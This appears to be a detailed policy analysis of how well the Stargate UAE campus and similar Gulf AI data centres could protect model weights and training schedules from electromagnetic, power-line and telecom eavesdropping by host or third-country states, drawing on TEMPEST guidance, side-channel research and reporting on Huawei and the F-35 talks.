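### What 2.5 kilometers of desert is worth

According to Data Center Map's *Stargate UAE*, the exact location of the site isn't public. The shape of the fence isn't known either, so the simplest model is a square of 26 square kilometers. Each side would be about 5.1 kilometers long, and a hall at the center would be about 2.55 kilometers from the nearest fence.

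In free space, the power of a radiated signal falls with the square of the distance. Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB), and every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power. Moving an antenna from 100 meters away to 2.55 kilometers away gives:

20 × log10(2,550 ÷ 100) ≈ 28 dB

The signal at the fence is therefore about 650 times weaker than at 100 meters. This figure assumes free space, with nothing to block, absorb or reflect the signal. Signals near flat ground usually fade faster, so an antenna low on the fence would probably pick up even less, while one on a tall mast would come closer to the free-space figure. Inspectable space also extends upward, and a distant fence does not stop a drone from flying 500 meters above the roof.

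The official rules don't count most of this distance. The widest band in both the Air Force manual and the 1995 installation guidance starts at 100 meters, so a hall 150 meters from the fence is in the same band as one 2.55 kilometers away. The other 28 dB is a safety margin, which could matter if the GPUs radiate more than ordinary office equipment or the eavesdropper has unusually good receivers.

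Few halls would get the full margin. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* assumes 100-megawatt buildings in its estimate for the first gigawatt. At that size, the full 5 gigawatts would need about 50 halls. If 49 stood in seven evenly spaced rows of seven, 24 would be in the outer ring, about 360 meters from the fence. A signal from one of these would reach the fence about 17 dB stronger than a signal from the center. Only the nine innermost halls would be more than a mile from the fence, beyond the antenna range that Jaikaran and Benson give.

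### Five smaller sites

The campus may never take this shape. According to The Straits Times, Reuters reported in September 2026 that the project would probably become a partly underground network of data centers across the UAE. Four of the six anonymous sources described the dispersal. Reuters couldn't determine how close the authorities were to finishing a new master plan. Stan (2026) notes in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that the plan has no independent confirmation. G42 said work was progressing as planned but that the details were under continuous review.

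The redesign would mostly affect later phases. Two of the sources expected the first phase to continue at the original site, with some added protection against air attack. The latest satellite image Epoch AI used, from November 2025, shows two partly built halls there. Epoch AI expects the first 200 megawatts from those halls in December 2026 and the full gigawatt around January 2028.

Suppose the UAE divides the same 26 square kilometers into five equal squares, each with a gigawatt of capacity. The halls would fit in the 5.2 square kilometers of each square. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* describes a planned campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 10 buildings and 2 gigawatts on 4.9 square kilometers.

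| | One site of 26 km² | Five sites of 5.2 km² |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each side | 5.1 km | 2.28 km |
| Center to nearest fence | 2.55 km | 1.14 km |
| Loss between 100 m and that distance | 28 dB | 21 dB |
| Outermost halls to nearest fence, if evenly spaced | About 360 m | About 380 m |
| Total length of fence | 20 km | 46 km |
| Land outside the fences but within a mile of them | 41 km² | 114 km² |

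A hall at the center would lose 7 dB of margin, so the signal at the fence would be five times stronger. The center would also be within the one-mile antenna range. The outermost halls would be no worse off, because the spacing between buildings stays about the same. Dispersal removes the best locations on the campus, so it matters most to a lab that would have put its weights in one of them.

Guarding the five sites might be a bigger problem than the weaker margin. Their fences would be more than twice as long in total as the original campus's, and the police would have nearly three times as much land to watch outside them. The five sites might also have less land in total than the original campus. If a single hall stood in the middle of half a square kilometer, the fence would be only about 350 meters away.

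### Concrete, earth and rock

Shielding can make up for lost distance fairly cheaply. The U.S. Air Force manual lists about 12 dB of attenuation for an eight-inch reinforced concrete wall, more than the 7 dB lost by splitting the campus. In free space, another 12 dB has the same effect as moving the fence four times as far away. The manual also lists about 20 dB for a concrete floor or ceiling poured on a steel pan. These figures are rough, since the same page gives a nominal 20 dB for six inches of reinforced concrete, more than for the eight-inch wall. Only concrete added for shielding would count as a gain, since the halls above ground would presumably have contained some anyway.

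Earth and rock should also weaken the signal, but how much depends on its frequency and the moisture in the ground. Dry sand and rock generally absorb less than wet clay, so desert ground probably provides less shielding. The tunnel also needs openings for people, air, power and coolant, and metal lines can carry signals out however thick the rock is.

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) and Tempest Protection for Facilities* (1990) treats shielding against a nuclear pulse together with shielding against eavesdropping, because both block radio energy, whether it is entering or leaving a building. For pulse protection, it warns against designs that nobody can validate with enough confidence, such as a large underground facility that relies partly on the earth above it but has many metal lines running through that earth. A tenant in the UAE should likewise want measurements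 from outside the finished tunnel before accepting rock cover in place of a wide fenced perimeter.

The most protected sites may not be intended for American tenants. According to the Reuters report, officials are considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The UAE's mountains are mainly in the emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, which control their own land, so a tenant there might have to deal with a different landlord and police force. An American data hall might also share a mountain with the Emirati military, whose tunnels Americans probably couldn't enter.

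Whether burial helps therefore depends on who is eavesdropping. Against a Chinese or Russian service, it would probably more than make up for a smaller fence, provided the builders filter the lines and control the entrances. But it could make eavesdropping easier for the host, because the host's contractors would dig the tunnels and know about every cavity behind the walls. The tenant also could not inspect a cavern from all sides, as it could a building on open sand.

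The redesign includes interceptors and electronic jammers to protect against air attack, according to three of the Reuters sources. Jamming might mask some emanations, but only while the jammer is on and only at the frequencies it uses. Many anti-drone systems find their targets by detecting radio signals. If the UAE installed such a system, its military would have a legitimate reason to keep sensitive receivers near the halls, and a tenant's guards would struggle to tell whether a receiver was also recording emanations from the GPUs.

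### Next to Al Dhafra Air Base

Two people confirmed to Reuters that the original site is on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi, near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. The base should make the surrounding desert riskier for a third country's spies, because military police have their own reasons to question anyone who lingers with radio equipment. Its radars and radios also add to the background noise.

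But the base also attracts spies. A foreign service that already watches American aircraft there could add the data halls to its targets from the same building. France, which appears in Cryptome's reading of the 1995 list of capable attackers, has long kept fighter aircraft at Al Dhafra. A French officer near the campus would have a legitimate reason to be there, though nothing suggests that France is spying on the campus.

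The US military has probably already assessed the emanation threat in the area. Under the June 2026 checklist in STIG Viewer, a major combatant command can do this for a whole theater of operations, so individual units don't have to. The assessment would be very useful to a lab next door, but it would almost certainly be classified. American troops at the base have no obvious right to search land on the campus unless the two governments have agreed otherwise.

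### Landlord, developer and tenant

Neither the U.S. Department of Commerce announcement nor the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* identifies the landowner. The land probably belongs to the emirate's government or a company close to it, but that is an inference.

More is known about who controls the buildings and chips. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reports that Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company, is developing the site, with OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia taking part. Epoch AI thinks that G42 probably owns the chips and that OpenAI will use them. OpenAI might therefore run its most valuable models at a site where others own the land, the building and the chips.

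Security depends on the type of contract. A lease of a whole hall could give the tenant exclusive possession, including the right to keep the landlord's staff out except in emergencies. A contract for computing capacity might give the customer no rights over the building. Neither would normally cover the road outside unless the parties wrote that in. If the landlord broke the agreement, an American company could insist on arbitration abroad, but a case would take months, and someone could plant or remove a receiver in one night.

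Saudi Arabia may present the same problem in a simpler form. The Public Investment Fund owns both Neom and Humain, so a tenant's landlord, the operator and the authority managing the district could all have the same owner at Oxagon.

### Who may search the van

A private company's guards have limited powers in the United States too. If a suspicious van stops on a public road outside a data center in Texas, the guards can't search it, so they call the sheriff. In Abu Dhabi they would call the Emirati police, who answer to a government that may itself want the information inside the data center.

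The table shows who could probably act in each place. Its entries are inferred from G42's role and the powers states normally have, because the security agreements for the campus don't appear to be public.

| Where the receiver might be | Who could probably search | What an American tenant would need |
|---|---|---|
| In the leased hall | The tenant's guards; Emirati police | Exclusive possession |
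| On open ground inside the fence | G42 or its security contractor; Emirati police | A right to patrol and remove devices |
| In another company's hall on the campus | That company; Emirati police | Access at short notice |
| In a vehicle on a public road | Emirati police | Police who come quickly when called |
| In a private building outside the fence | The occupant; Emirati police | The same, plus a reason that the police accept |

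A 2001 U.S. Air Force manual addresses a version of this problem on bases under foreign control. It counts land there as inspectable space if the U.S. government, working with the host's security forces, can identify or remove an interceptor. It excludes areas that Americans may not visit or can visit only with more than an hour's notice. The Air Force evidently thought an hour was too short to hide an interception operation, though someone could hide a small modern receiver in minutes.

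Part of Zayed Military City would fail this test if the UAE refused to let Americans in, as former officials told Middle East Eye. Any building on the AI campus that a tenant could visit only by appointment would also fail. According to Semafor, G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and other companies in October 2025, and each would want to keep its competitors out of its own halls. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the campus will also include a science park, which would presumably bring visiting researchers from many countries inside the outer fence.

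A 5-gigawatt project needs contractors' yards, workers' housing and warehouses, and some of these will probably be just outside the fence, on land that is now empty. The Air Force required staff to repeat their reviews whenever the inspectable space shrank or expanded. A private tenant would need to learn about a new building before it went up, and ideally have a say in who could rent it.

### Foreign neighbors within 100 meters

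ODNI's TEMPEST checklist for SCIFs requires applicants to map any area within 100 meters of the SCIF that its staff can't readily enter and that foreign nationals occupy or foreign companies control. The checklist makes no exception for friendly countries or for the landlord, so this question is more awkward to answer in Abu Dhabi than in Virginia.

To an American applicant, G42 is a foreign company, at least until it becomes a US company, as BIS expects. A hall in the exact center of the campus could therefore be surrounded by 2.55 kilometers of sand and still have foreign-controlled land on every side. Whether the applicant had to include that land on the map would depend on the tenant's access to it. The applicant could leave it off if American guards could walk across it at any time, but would have to include a locked G42 control room 40 meters away.

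The form also covers shared buildings. If the US government doesn't control all of a multistory building, applicants must name everyone else who occupies the same floor or the floors above and below, and identify any foreign nationals among them. They must also list any nongovernment organizations on the other side of a shared wall. If a lab rented half a data hall and G42 kept its own servers in the other half, only a wall would separate the lab from a foreign company.

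None of this would automatically rule out a site, since the CTTA might decide that shielding one wall is enough. A commercial lab doesn't have to fill in the form, but it could learn a lot by trying to draw the map. If it couldn't find out who occupied the nearest buildings, that would be a good reason to negotiate further before signing.

### A wide perimeter with only host guards

If Emirati guards alone patrolled all 26 square kilometers, and were honest, numerous and well trained, a Chinese technician would have to stay outside the fence, bribe a guard or get the UAE's permission. That would probably be better protection than an American company could provide by itself in a foreign country.

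The fence offers almost no protection against the UAE. An Emirati intelligence officer could borrow a patrol truck and park it 20 meters from the hall, where the signal would be 42 dB stronger than at the fence, or about 16,000 times as powerful. Nobody would find the truck suspicious. The spy manager in the Air Force's thought experiment would take hardly any risk, because the people most likely to discover the operation would be colleagues.

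Whether such a perimeter counts as inspectable space depends on whose legal authority counts. NSTISSC's definition required legal authority to exist but didn't specify whose, so under a literal reading the authority of the Emirati guards would be enough. The Air Force's reading is stricter and requires the US government to have the authority, even if it acts jointly with the host. The stricter reading makes more sense because a host that had planted a receiver would not want to remove it, even though it had the legal authority to do so.

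The CTTA normally validates one map with one boundary for each site, which works when the same guards keep everyone out. A Gulf campus would be better off with two boundaries. The outer one, at the fence, would apply to threats from third countries. The inner one would apply to threats from the host and enclose only the ground that the tenant's own guards could search without asking permission. If the tenant had no rights outside its building, the inner boundary would be the wall of the hall.

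Moving that boundary outward would take little land. A belt 100 meters wide around a hall measuring 200 by 100 meters covers about nine hectares, less than half a percent of the campus. The tenant would need the right to patrol the belt, dig it up, remove anything it found, and keep other people's vehicles and buildings off it. Emirati police could join the patrols but not patrol alone. The UAE would give up very little by agreeing, so a refusal would be informative. BIS could also make such belts a condition of extending G42's export approval.

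The belt would have weaknesses. Someone could bury a device before the tenant took over, so the ground would need a thorough search at the start. The host would keep its police powers and could order everyone out during an emergency. In a country under missile attack, American guards might often have to take shelter and leave the belt to whoever stayed outside. Power cables and cooling pipes would also have to cross the belt, and a patrol on the surface can't see anything attached to them farther along.

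## Power, cooling and other utilities supplied by the host

A fence gives very little protection against conducted emanations, because the conductors run through it. A radio signal fades over 2.5 kilometers of desert, but the current in a power cable is almost the same at both ends. Whoever owns the substation can therefore measure a hall's consumption as easily as someone standing next to the hall. High-frequency signals are harder to pick up at that distance, because transformers and long cables tend to block them.

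Pipes and ducts can also carry signals, because equipment radiates onto nearby metal, which conducts the signal wherever the metal leads. In its 1995 installation guidance, NSTISSC recommended keeping even the equipment that radiates least half a meter from metal that leaves the inspectable space, if that space extends less than 20 meters. A liquid-cooled GPU can't meet this recommendation, because its coolant flows through a metal plate on top of the chip.

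### Who supplies the two campuses

In the SCIF TEMPEST checklist, ODNI asks applicants where their power lines leave the facility and what they connect to. Applicants must state whether the power comes from a host-nation source or a US-controlled generator, and describe the material, number and voltage of the lines. They must also trace every duct and pipe that leaves the room, and list any filters, grounding measures or non-conductive sections.

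In Abu Dhabi, the state has a large role in supplying power to data centers. The finished campus will use nuclear, solar and gas power, according to a State Department description in MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus*. The 1-gigawatt Al Dhafra gas plant, now under construction, is meant to supply data centers. Sustainability ME News' *TAQA, EWEC Reach Financial Close on 1 GW Al Dhafra Power Plant* reports that TAQA, Abu Dhabi's state-controlled energy company, will build, own and operate the plant. TAQA's transmission company will connect new power plants to the places that need the electricity.

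The Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC) will buy the plant's output for 24 years. EWEC also forecasts demand, plans capacity and decides which plants run, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026). A customer as large as Stargate UAE probably has to tell EWEC in advance how much power it will need, so the host may know about a big training run before it starts.

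About 85% of the plant's financing is debt, and Sustainability ME News lists two Chinese state banks, ICBC and the Agricultural Bank of China, among the lenders. A loan doesn't give a bank access to a customer's meter. At most, the banks might receive reports on the plant's total output, which would reveal little about any one hall.

Less is public about Saudi Arabia. The Public Investment Fund owns most of the Saudi Electricity Company, and Neom set up its own utility, Enowa. The fund could therefore control the power supply at Oxagon as well as the land and the data center.

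| Checklist question | Stargate UAE | Humain at Oxagon |
|---|---|---|
| Host-nation power? | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |
| US-controlled generator? | None publicly known | None publicly known |
| Where do the power lines lead? | Probably to TAQA's grid | Probably to Neom's grid or the national one |
| Number and voltage of lines | Not public | Not public |
| Pipes and ducts | Unavoidable, but the cooling design isn't public | Same |
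| Filters, grounding and non-conductive sections | Not public | Not public |

One outlet, Aigazine, reports in *OpenAI Building UAE AI Site with 1GW Power Capacity* that Stargate UAE has turbines on site, with a theoretical peak of 1.3 gigawatts and about 1 gigawatt usable in the desert heat. This is a weak source, and the usable figure matches the capacity of TAQA's plant, so the article may be describing that plant. Satellite images may settle some of these questions as construction continues. Epoch AI's map of the site already has labels for substations, on-site power, backup power and cooling.

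### What a power company can learn from the load

Training a large model makes a data center's power draw rise and fall about once a second, because all the chips calculate at once and then draw less power while they exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to find this pattern in readings from a single meter for a whole facility. The method was designed to help inspectors enforce AI agreements, but a host's power company could also use it.

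The pulse speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links clog, so the detector tracks it over time, using a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. In simulations where the operator wasn't trying to hide the training, the detector identified at least 96% of five-minute recordings of training, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less.

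An ordinary billing meter averages over many minutes, so it would miss the pulse in a training run's power draw. But grid operators also use much faster instruments, and they would have good reason to install one here. If a single training run filled a 200-megawatt hall and its power fell by 30% in every cycle, the grid would have to absorb a 60-megawatt swing about once a second. TAQA could therefore record evidence of training during routine grid monitoring.

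The evidence is simulated because facility-scale measurements are proprietary. Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training on published power data but had to build their own model of inference, the everyday running of a finished AI model. They acknowledge that other periodic loads, including some bulk inference, could look like training.

Even so, a power company could probably learn when a large run starts and stops, and roughly how big it is. A steady draw of 200 megawatts implies about 100,000 GPUs. If each does 10^15 useful operations a second, a 90-day run comes to about 8 × 10^26 operations. A rival government could use this to estimate when a lab's next model will be ready and how much computation went into it.

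The host would easily notice the total consumption even without a fast meter. Chambers cites an estimate that all the UAE's data centers used about 3 terawatt-hours in 2025. At full load, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would add 1.75 terawatt-hours a year, and the full gigawatt would add almost 9.

In a 2004 questionnaire, Boeing asked how likely unauthorized people were to pinpoint the exact hours of classified processing. The timing of a training run may not count as a compromising emanation, though, because it doesn't reveal the information inside the machines. A CTTA could therefore approve a hall whose training schedule was obvious to the power company.

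### What researchers have measured closer to the chip

Probes inside the server reveal more. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 data-center GPU and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief, deep dip in power as the chip updated the model's weights.

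*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* describes continuous monitoring of the same type of GPU, with 23.4 hours of recordings. The monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It needed reference recordings of the permitted work from the same GPU. An inspector could demand these recordings, but an eavesdropper would find them hard to get.

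Power readings can also reveal something about a model's design. *Energon* (2025) reports that power traces from an Nvidia A40 varied with the number of layers and attention heads (parallel units within a layer) in the model it was running.

None of these experiments recovered a single weight.

### Why the weights are much harder to get

A slow meter can't collect enough data to reveal a model's full weights. Two terabytes of weights are 1.6 × 10^13 bits. A meter that takes two 16-bit readings a second collects 32 bits a second, so collecting that many would take about 16,000 years, even if every bit it recorded were about the weights. At 10 million readings a second, the rate Gargiulo and Kulp used, the minimum falls to 28 hours. A fast tap could therefore collect enough data in principle, but almost all of it would be noise.

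Noise grows with the number of chips, but only as the square root of that number, because random fluctuations from independent chips partly cancel out. Among 100,000 GPUs, the background noise obscuring one chip's signal is about 316 times larger than for that chip alone. An eavesdropper can compensate by averaging recordings, but would need 100,000 times as many.

This estimate assumes, in the eavesdropper's favor, that the signal on the power line is as clear as the radio signal Horvath and colleagues recorded a meter from a gaming card. They used 2 million recordings, so an eavesdropper at the substation would need 200 billion. Collecting those at 50 a second would take 127 years. On the feed to a single rack of 72 GPUs, it would take 33 days. Real taps would need longer in both places because the servers' power supplies smooth the current, but a tap inside the hall is still far more dangerous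 than one at the substation.

A larger hall makes the weights harder to recover but the training schedule easier to detect. The training pulse comes from chips working in step, so it grows in proportion to their number, much faster than the noise.

These estimates are less reassuring about encryption keys. At 32 bits a second, even the slow meter could in principle collect as many bits as a 256-bit key contains in eight seconds. The calculations that use a key happen far too fast for the meter to record, but a fast tap near the machine that holds the key would be a real concern.

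### Filtering 289,000 amperes

An office that handles secrets can put a filter on its power line. A 200-megawatt hall draws too much current for that. With an ordinary three-phase supply at 400 volts, and current and voltage in step, the total is:

200,000,000 ÷ (√3 × 400) ≈ 289,000 amperes

Builders would have to divide this current among many feeds. If each feed carried 4,000 amperes, a plausible size for a large low-voltage feed, the hall would need at least 73, and about twice as many if every feed had a backup. Filtering at the racks is another option. About 1,400 racks would each draw around 200 amperes, which commercial filters can handle.

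Filtering at the substation might be easier because the current is lower there, only about 875 amperes for the same power at 132,000 volts. But it would leave every cable between the substation and the racks unprotected, and the host may own the substation. NSTISSC also found that filtering a whole facility at once is expensive and generally less effective than filtering each piece of equipment. High currents can saturate the filter's magnetic parts, which then stop working properly.

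A data hall might not need power filters under the 1995 guidance, in which NSTISSC exempted facilities with an average load of at least 100 kilovolt-amperes if their transformer is within the inspectable space. A 200-megawatt hall is 2,000 times that threshold. The guidance doesn't explain the exemption, but presumably one machine's signal is hard to find in such a large load. That reasoning makes sense for protecting weights, but much less for concealing a training run in which all the machines pulse together.

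The exemption also depends on whose inspectable space counts. Under the stricter reading, a transformer on ground that only G42's guards may search is outside the tenant's inspectable space. A tenant could solve this by having the transformers inside the belt of land it controls.

Filters can't hide the load curve, because they have to let through the 50-hertz current that powers the hall, and the training pulse appears as a slow rise and fall in that current. Specifications for secure facilities commonly require full blocking only from 14 kilohertz upward, but Gargiulo and Kulp found that most of the AI signal on the GPU cable was below about 20 kilohertz. A standard filter could therefore let through much of any signal that gets past the server's power supply.

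A filter usually sends the signals it removes into the grounding system, and from there they can circulate through other metal or radiate again. If every hall on a campus shares the landlord's grounding network, a tenant needs to know where that network leads. The tenant can't disconnect from it, because grounding protects people from electric shocks.

Some uninterruptible power supplies provide better isolation because they convert the incoming alternating current to direct current and back again, which should block most fast signals. Operators sometimes bypass the conversion to save energy, which would also remove much of the isolation. Designs with a motor and a generator on one shaft in a shared housing may not isolate the two sides either.

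### Generators, batteries and plastic pipe

On-site generation would remove the cable to the host's grid, provided the hall never needed the grid as a backup. In Abu Dhabi, a company can get a "self-supply" license to run its own generators, according to Chambers. The generators would protect against the host only if the tenant controlled them. If TAQA or G42 owned the turbines, the host could still meter the hall's power, and from closer to the hall. Even a tenant with its own turbines would probably buy gas from a state company, which could infer the hall's average consumption from the amount of fuel, though not the one-second pulse.

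Batteries can smooth out the pulse by discharging while the chips calculate and recharging while they communicate. For a 60-megawatt swing with two equal half-second phases, the batteries would supply 30 megawatts for half a second. That is only about 4 kilowatt-hours, much less than an electric car's battery holds, but the electronics have to handle the full 30 megawatts. Kimpson and colleagues note that constant cycling would also wear out the batteries and waste some energy. Grid operators might want them anyway, because they would steady the network.

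The batteries would have to be inside the tenant's boundary, since anyone who could tap the cable between them and the GPUs could still detect the pulse. The batteries also wouldn't hide when a run starts or how long it lasts. Supplying 200 megawatts for a day takes 4.8 gigawatt-hours. Abu Dhabi is building 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries alongside 5.2 gigawatts of solar power, according to MEED's *AI accelerates UAE power generation projects sector* (2025). Those batteries could run the hall for about four days, but they would be on the host's side of the meter.

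A tenant could instead change the training schedule. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways to disguise the pulse, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle hid it well. The most effective version escaped detection in 73% of five-minute recordings but in only 13% of runs after a full day. In a small training test, it took 93% more computation to reach the same result, an increase few labs would accept to keep the dates of a training run secret.

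Optical fiber is a more complete solution for the control lines of pumps, breakers and sensors. Glass doesn't conduct electricity, and ODNI lets applicants with fiber skip the questions about filters on signal lines. But some fiber cables contain steel for strength, and NSTISSC recommended treating those like metal cables if they carry sensitive data. The converters at each end are electrical and can still leak signals. Fiber also doesn't stop someone from tampering with the line.

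The usual remedy for pipes and air ducts is a non-conductive section at the boundary of the inspectable space. This breaks the path through the metal, although water inside a plastic pipe still conducts a little. Safety codes may forbid plastic in sprinklers or pressurized systems. Liquid-cooled racks often already have rubber hoses, which could provide the same break closer to the chips if the hoses contain no metal.

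An outside company that supplied chilled water, as is common in UAE cities, could estimate a data center's electrical load without an electrical signal. Almost all the power that enters a data hall becomes heat, and the company could calculate the heat removed from the water's flow and temperature change. Removing 200 megawatts with water that warms by 10°C takes about 4.8 metric tons of water a second. The resulting load curve would be blurred over minutes. Chillers on the tenant's own site would keep this information inside, unless they evaporated water that a utility had to replace.

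### The people who maintain the lines

NSTISSC told reviewers to consider power technicians, who have an unusually good reason to be near the equipment. Their work involves carrying electronic instruments, opening locked cabinets and leaving recording devices behind. A guard without electrical training couldn't tell a power-quality recorder from a device that also collected signals for an intelligence service.

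At Stargate UAE, many of these workers would probably be employees or contractors of state-controlled companies. Emirati intelligence could ask TAQA for its records or send an officer with a repair crew. A foreign intelligence service could try to recruit one of the technicians. A technician with access to the rack feeds would be more useful, because the signals there are much clearer than at the substation.

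The tenant can limit the danger by deciding where the utility's responsibility ends. If TAQA's equipment stops at a meter near the fence, its workers have no routine reason to enter the hall. The tenant would own the transformers, cables and switchgear beyond that point, and its vetted electricians would maintain them. They could inspect and seal the cabinets, and recheck them after any outside visit. The host would still see the load curve, but the tenant could ask for contractual limits on how finely TAQA records it and who receives the data.

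Any such agreement might not hold in an emergency, when the host could insist on entering for safety reasons or cut off the power if the tenant refused. A deliberate fault would look like any other at first, and a tenant whose data hall had lost power would be under pressure to admit the first repair crew that arrived. If the tenant had several days of fuel for its own generators, it could make the crew wait until an electrician it trusted was there to watch.

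## Host telecommunications and Chinese-built network equipment nearby

Network technicians, like electricians, have good reasons to open cabinets and leave equipment behind. Around a Gulf campus some of that equipment comes from Huawei, a Chinese company that US officials have long accused of being able to spy for Beijing. Public arguments about Huawei tend to merge three dangers that need different defenses:

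- The host's phone companies could copy data as it crosses their cables. Encryption protects against this.
- A switch or router inside the campus could divert data, possibly before anyone encrypts it. A tenant can avoid this by buying from suppliers it trusts.
- A phone mast or roadside cabinet outside the fence could contain a radio receiver that picks up compromising emanations. Encryption doesn't help, because chips have to decrypt data before they can compute with it, and the tenant has no say over what is on the mast.

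Of the mast, cables and switches, only the mast falls within a TEMPEST review. A spy service would probably try the cables and switches first, since they carry the data itself.

### Carriers and cables

The UAE has only two telecom operators, e& (formerly Etisalat) and du, and a federal investment fund is the largest shareholder in each. O'Grady's *TDRA extends licences of e& and du for 20 years* reports that the regulator has renewed both licenses for another 20 years. In Saudi Arabia, the Public Investment Fund, which owns Humain, also owns most of stc, the country's biggest operator. A tenant in either country would therefore probably send its data over lines that the host state controls.

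Undersea cables carry most of the traffic between the Gulf and other continents. Carriers usually own them jointly, and a local carrier often runs the station where the cable comes ashore. For example, du, stc and Chinese state carriers all own shares in SEA-ME-WE 5, which runs from Singapore to France. A tenant would struggle to find routes that avoid every company it distrusts.

A carrier that copied all of a tenant's well-encrypted traffic couldn't read it, but would know when data moved, how much there was and where it went. Two terabytes of weights would fill a 10-gigabit-per-second line for about 27 minutes, so the carrier might guess that a new model had arrived. The tenant could hide the transfer by always filling the line's spare capacity with dummy data. But the carrier could still keep its copy for years in case someone obtained the key.

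US controls at the Abu Dhabi campus would probably prohibit Chinese technology and restrict the employment of Chinese nationals, according to two Reuters sources in The New Arab's *US-UAE multi-billion dollar AI data campus deal not finalised* (June 2025). Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, is a partner in the first phase, and G42 had already removed its own Chinese hardware. It is unclear whether the prohibition became binding, because the security terms aren't public and G42 no longer needs chip licenses.

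### Huawei's place in Gulf networks now

A ban on Chinese equipment inside a data center site wouldn't affect the UAE's public network outside it, where Huawei is a major supplier. In 2019 Etisalat said Huawei would build 300 5G towers in six months, and du also chose Huawei as a 5G partner. By late 2021 Huawei was the country's primary 5G provider, according to Breaking Defense's *Will the UAE actually get F-35?* (2021). The New Arab reported that Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were both still active in the UAE in June 2025.

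Some of the UAE's newer equipment comes from Western companies. The operator e& chose the American company Ciena to supply an optical network for growing cloud and AI traffic, according to Tanner's *e& UAE taps Ciena to deploy future-proof DWDM network*. Finland's Nokia supplies part of du's latest 5G network, according to Tanner's *Du and Nokia deploy six-carrier aggregation tech on 5G-A network*.

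The supplier for another new network is harder to identify. In June 2026 e& awarded a contract for what it called the world's first commercial mobile network in the upper 6-gigahertz band. TradeArabia's *e& plans world's first commercial U6GHz network in UAE* (2026) calls the winner "a strategic infrastructure partner." Al Bayan's *«إي آند» تعتمد أول شبكة تجارية في العالم تدعم نطاق «U6GHz»* (2026) says the launch was due in the second half of the year. Huawei is an obvious candidate because it has promoted this band heavily, but that is a guess.

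The best recent evidence on Saudi Arabia comes from American intelligence. Ynet's *US intelligence fears China could access F-35 technology in $24B Saudi deal* (2026) says that a Defense Intelligence Agency report examined the kingdom's use of Chinese telecommunications equipment, and that officials asked whether Riyadh would remove Huawei and ZTE products from certain sites. The question suggests that the equipment was still there in 2026.

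Neither country appears to have announced a removal of Chinese equipment from its mobile networks in 2025 or 2026. No public map identifies masts by manufacturer, so an outsider can't tell who made the ones nearest either campus.

### Fighter jets in exchange for removing Huawei

The US government has already tried to get Huawei out of the UAE's networks by making the company's removal a condition for selling the country the F-35 stealth fighter. The sale was part of a $23 billion package that also included armed drones and munitions. The two governments concluded the deal in January 2021, in the last hours of the first Trump administration.

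The most detailed account of the terms is Bloomberg's *Biden Prods UAE to Dump Huawei, Sowing Doubts on Key F-35 Sale*, from June 2021, which relies on anonymous sources. Trump's officials had at first persuaded the Emiratis to replace Huawei, but the Emiratis insisted on more ambiguous wording in the final deal. The Biden administration then asked the UAE to remove Huawei's equipment within four years, before the first jets were due in 2026 or 2027. If the UAE had agreed, the equipment would have been gone by about the time the two presidents unveiled the AI campus.

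American officials mainly feared that Huawei's presence in the commercial network would let China spy on pilots and contractors at the bases. They were less worried about the F-35's own communications, which they considered relatively safe. They also warned that a dense 5G network near the bases could passively track aircraft and their operators without the host's knowledge, according to the Washington Institute's *Unpacking the UAE F-35 Negotiations*.

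That warning resembles the emanation concern because it involves masts that only receive signals. But a mast that is very good at tracking pilots could still be useless against a data hall, because phones and aircraft radios are designed to send signals over long distances, while a GPU leaks its signals by accident.

The UAE's main objections were time and price. Its officials said they needed more than four years and an affordable replacement, and the talks depended partly on whether Samsung, Ericsson or Nokia could provide one. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the president's special envoy to China, said publicly that any alternative had to compete on technology as well as price. Yousef Al Otaiba, the ambassador in Washington, had written in 2020 that no report had shown the UAE diverting US technology to an adversary.

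The Emiratis also disputed the danger. Du's chief technology officer said in 2019 that the company had its own laboratories and had seen no evidence of security holes specific to 5G, according to C4ISRNET's *F-35 fighters, 5G networks*. The UAE maintained that Huawei's 5G would stay separate from military systems. Emily Harding, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called this "an optimistic aspiration," because civilian and military systems tend to overlap. Andreas Krieg, of King's College London, said that even on separate frequencies, military and civilian signals would pass through the same mast.

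The UAE suspended the F-35 talks in December 2021, days after announcing the purchase of 80 French Rafale fighters. An official cited technical requirements, "sovereign operational restrictions" and a cost-benefit analysis, according to Business Insider India's *UAE suspends $23 billion F-35 fighter jet deal with the US* (2021). The War Zone's *UAE F-35 Stealth Fighter Deal Hangs By A Thread* describes a UAE letter that reportedly withdrew the country's acceptance of the sale.

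The F-35 talks never recovered, and the UAE was still making little progress toward buying the jet in May 2024 (Gosselin-Malo, 2024, *Emirati F-35 prospects languish amid high-stakes Chinese, US courting*). In October 2026 the UAE made another deal with France, for the newer Rafale F5 (Rahman and Rose, 2026, *UAE and France deepen defence ties with Rafale F5 fighter-jet deal*).

Huawei was only one cause of the breakdown, since the two sides also disagreed about how the UAE could use the jets. The United States has been flexible about Huawei elsewhere. According to the Washington Institute, South Korea stayed in the F-35 program even though it was the only partner that neither restricted Huawei nor chose other 5G suppliers.

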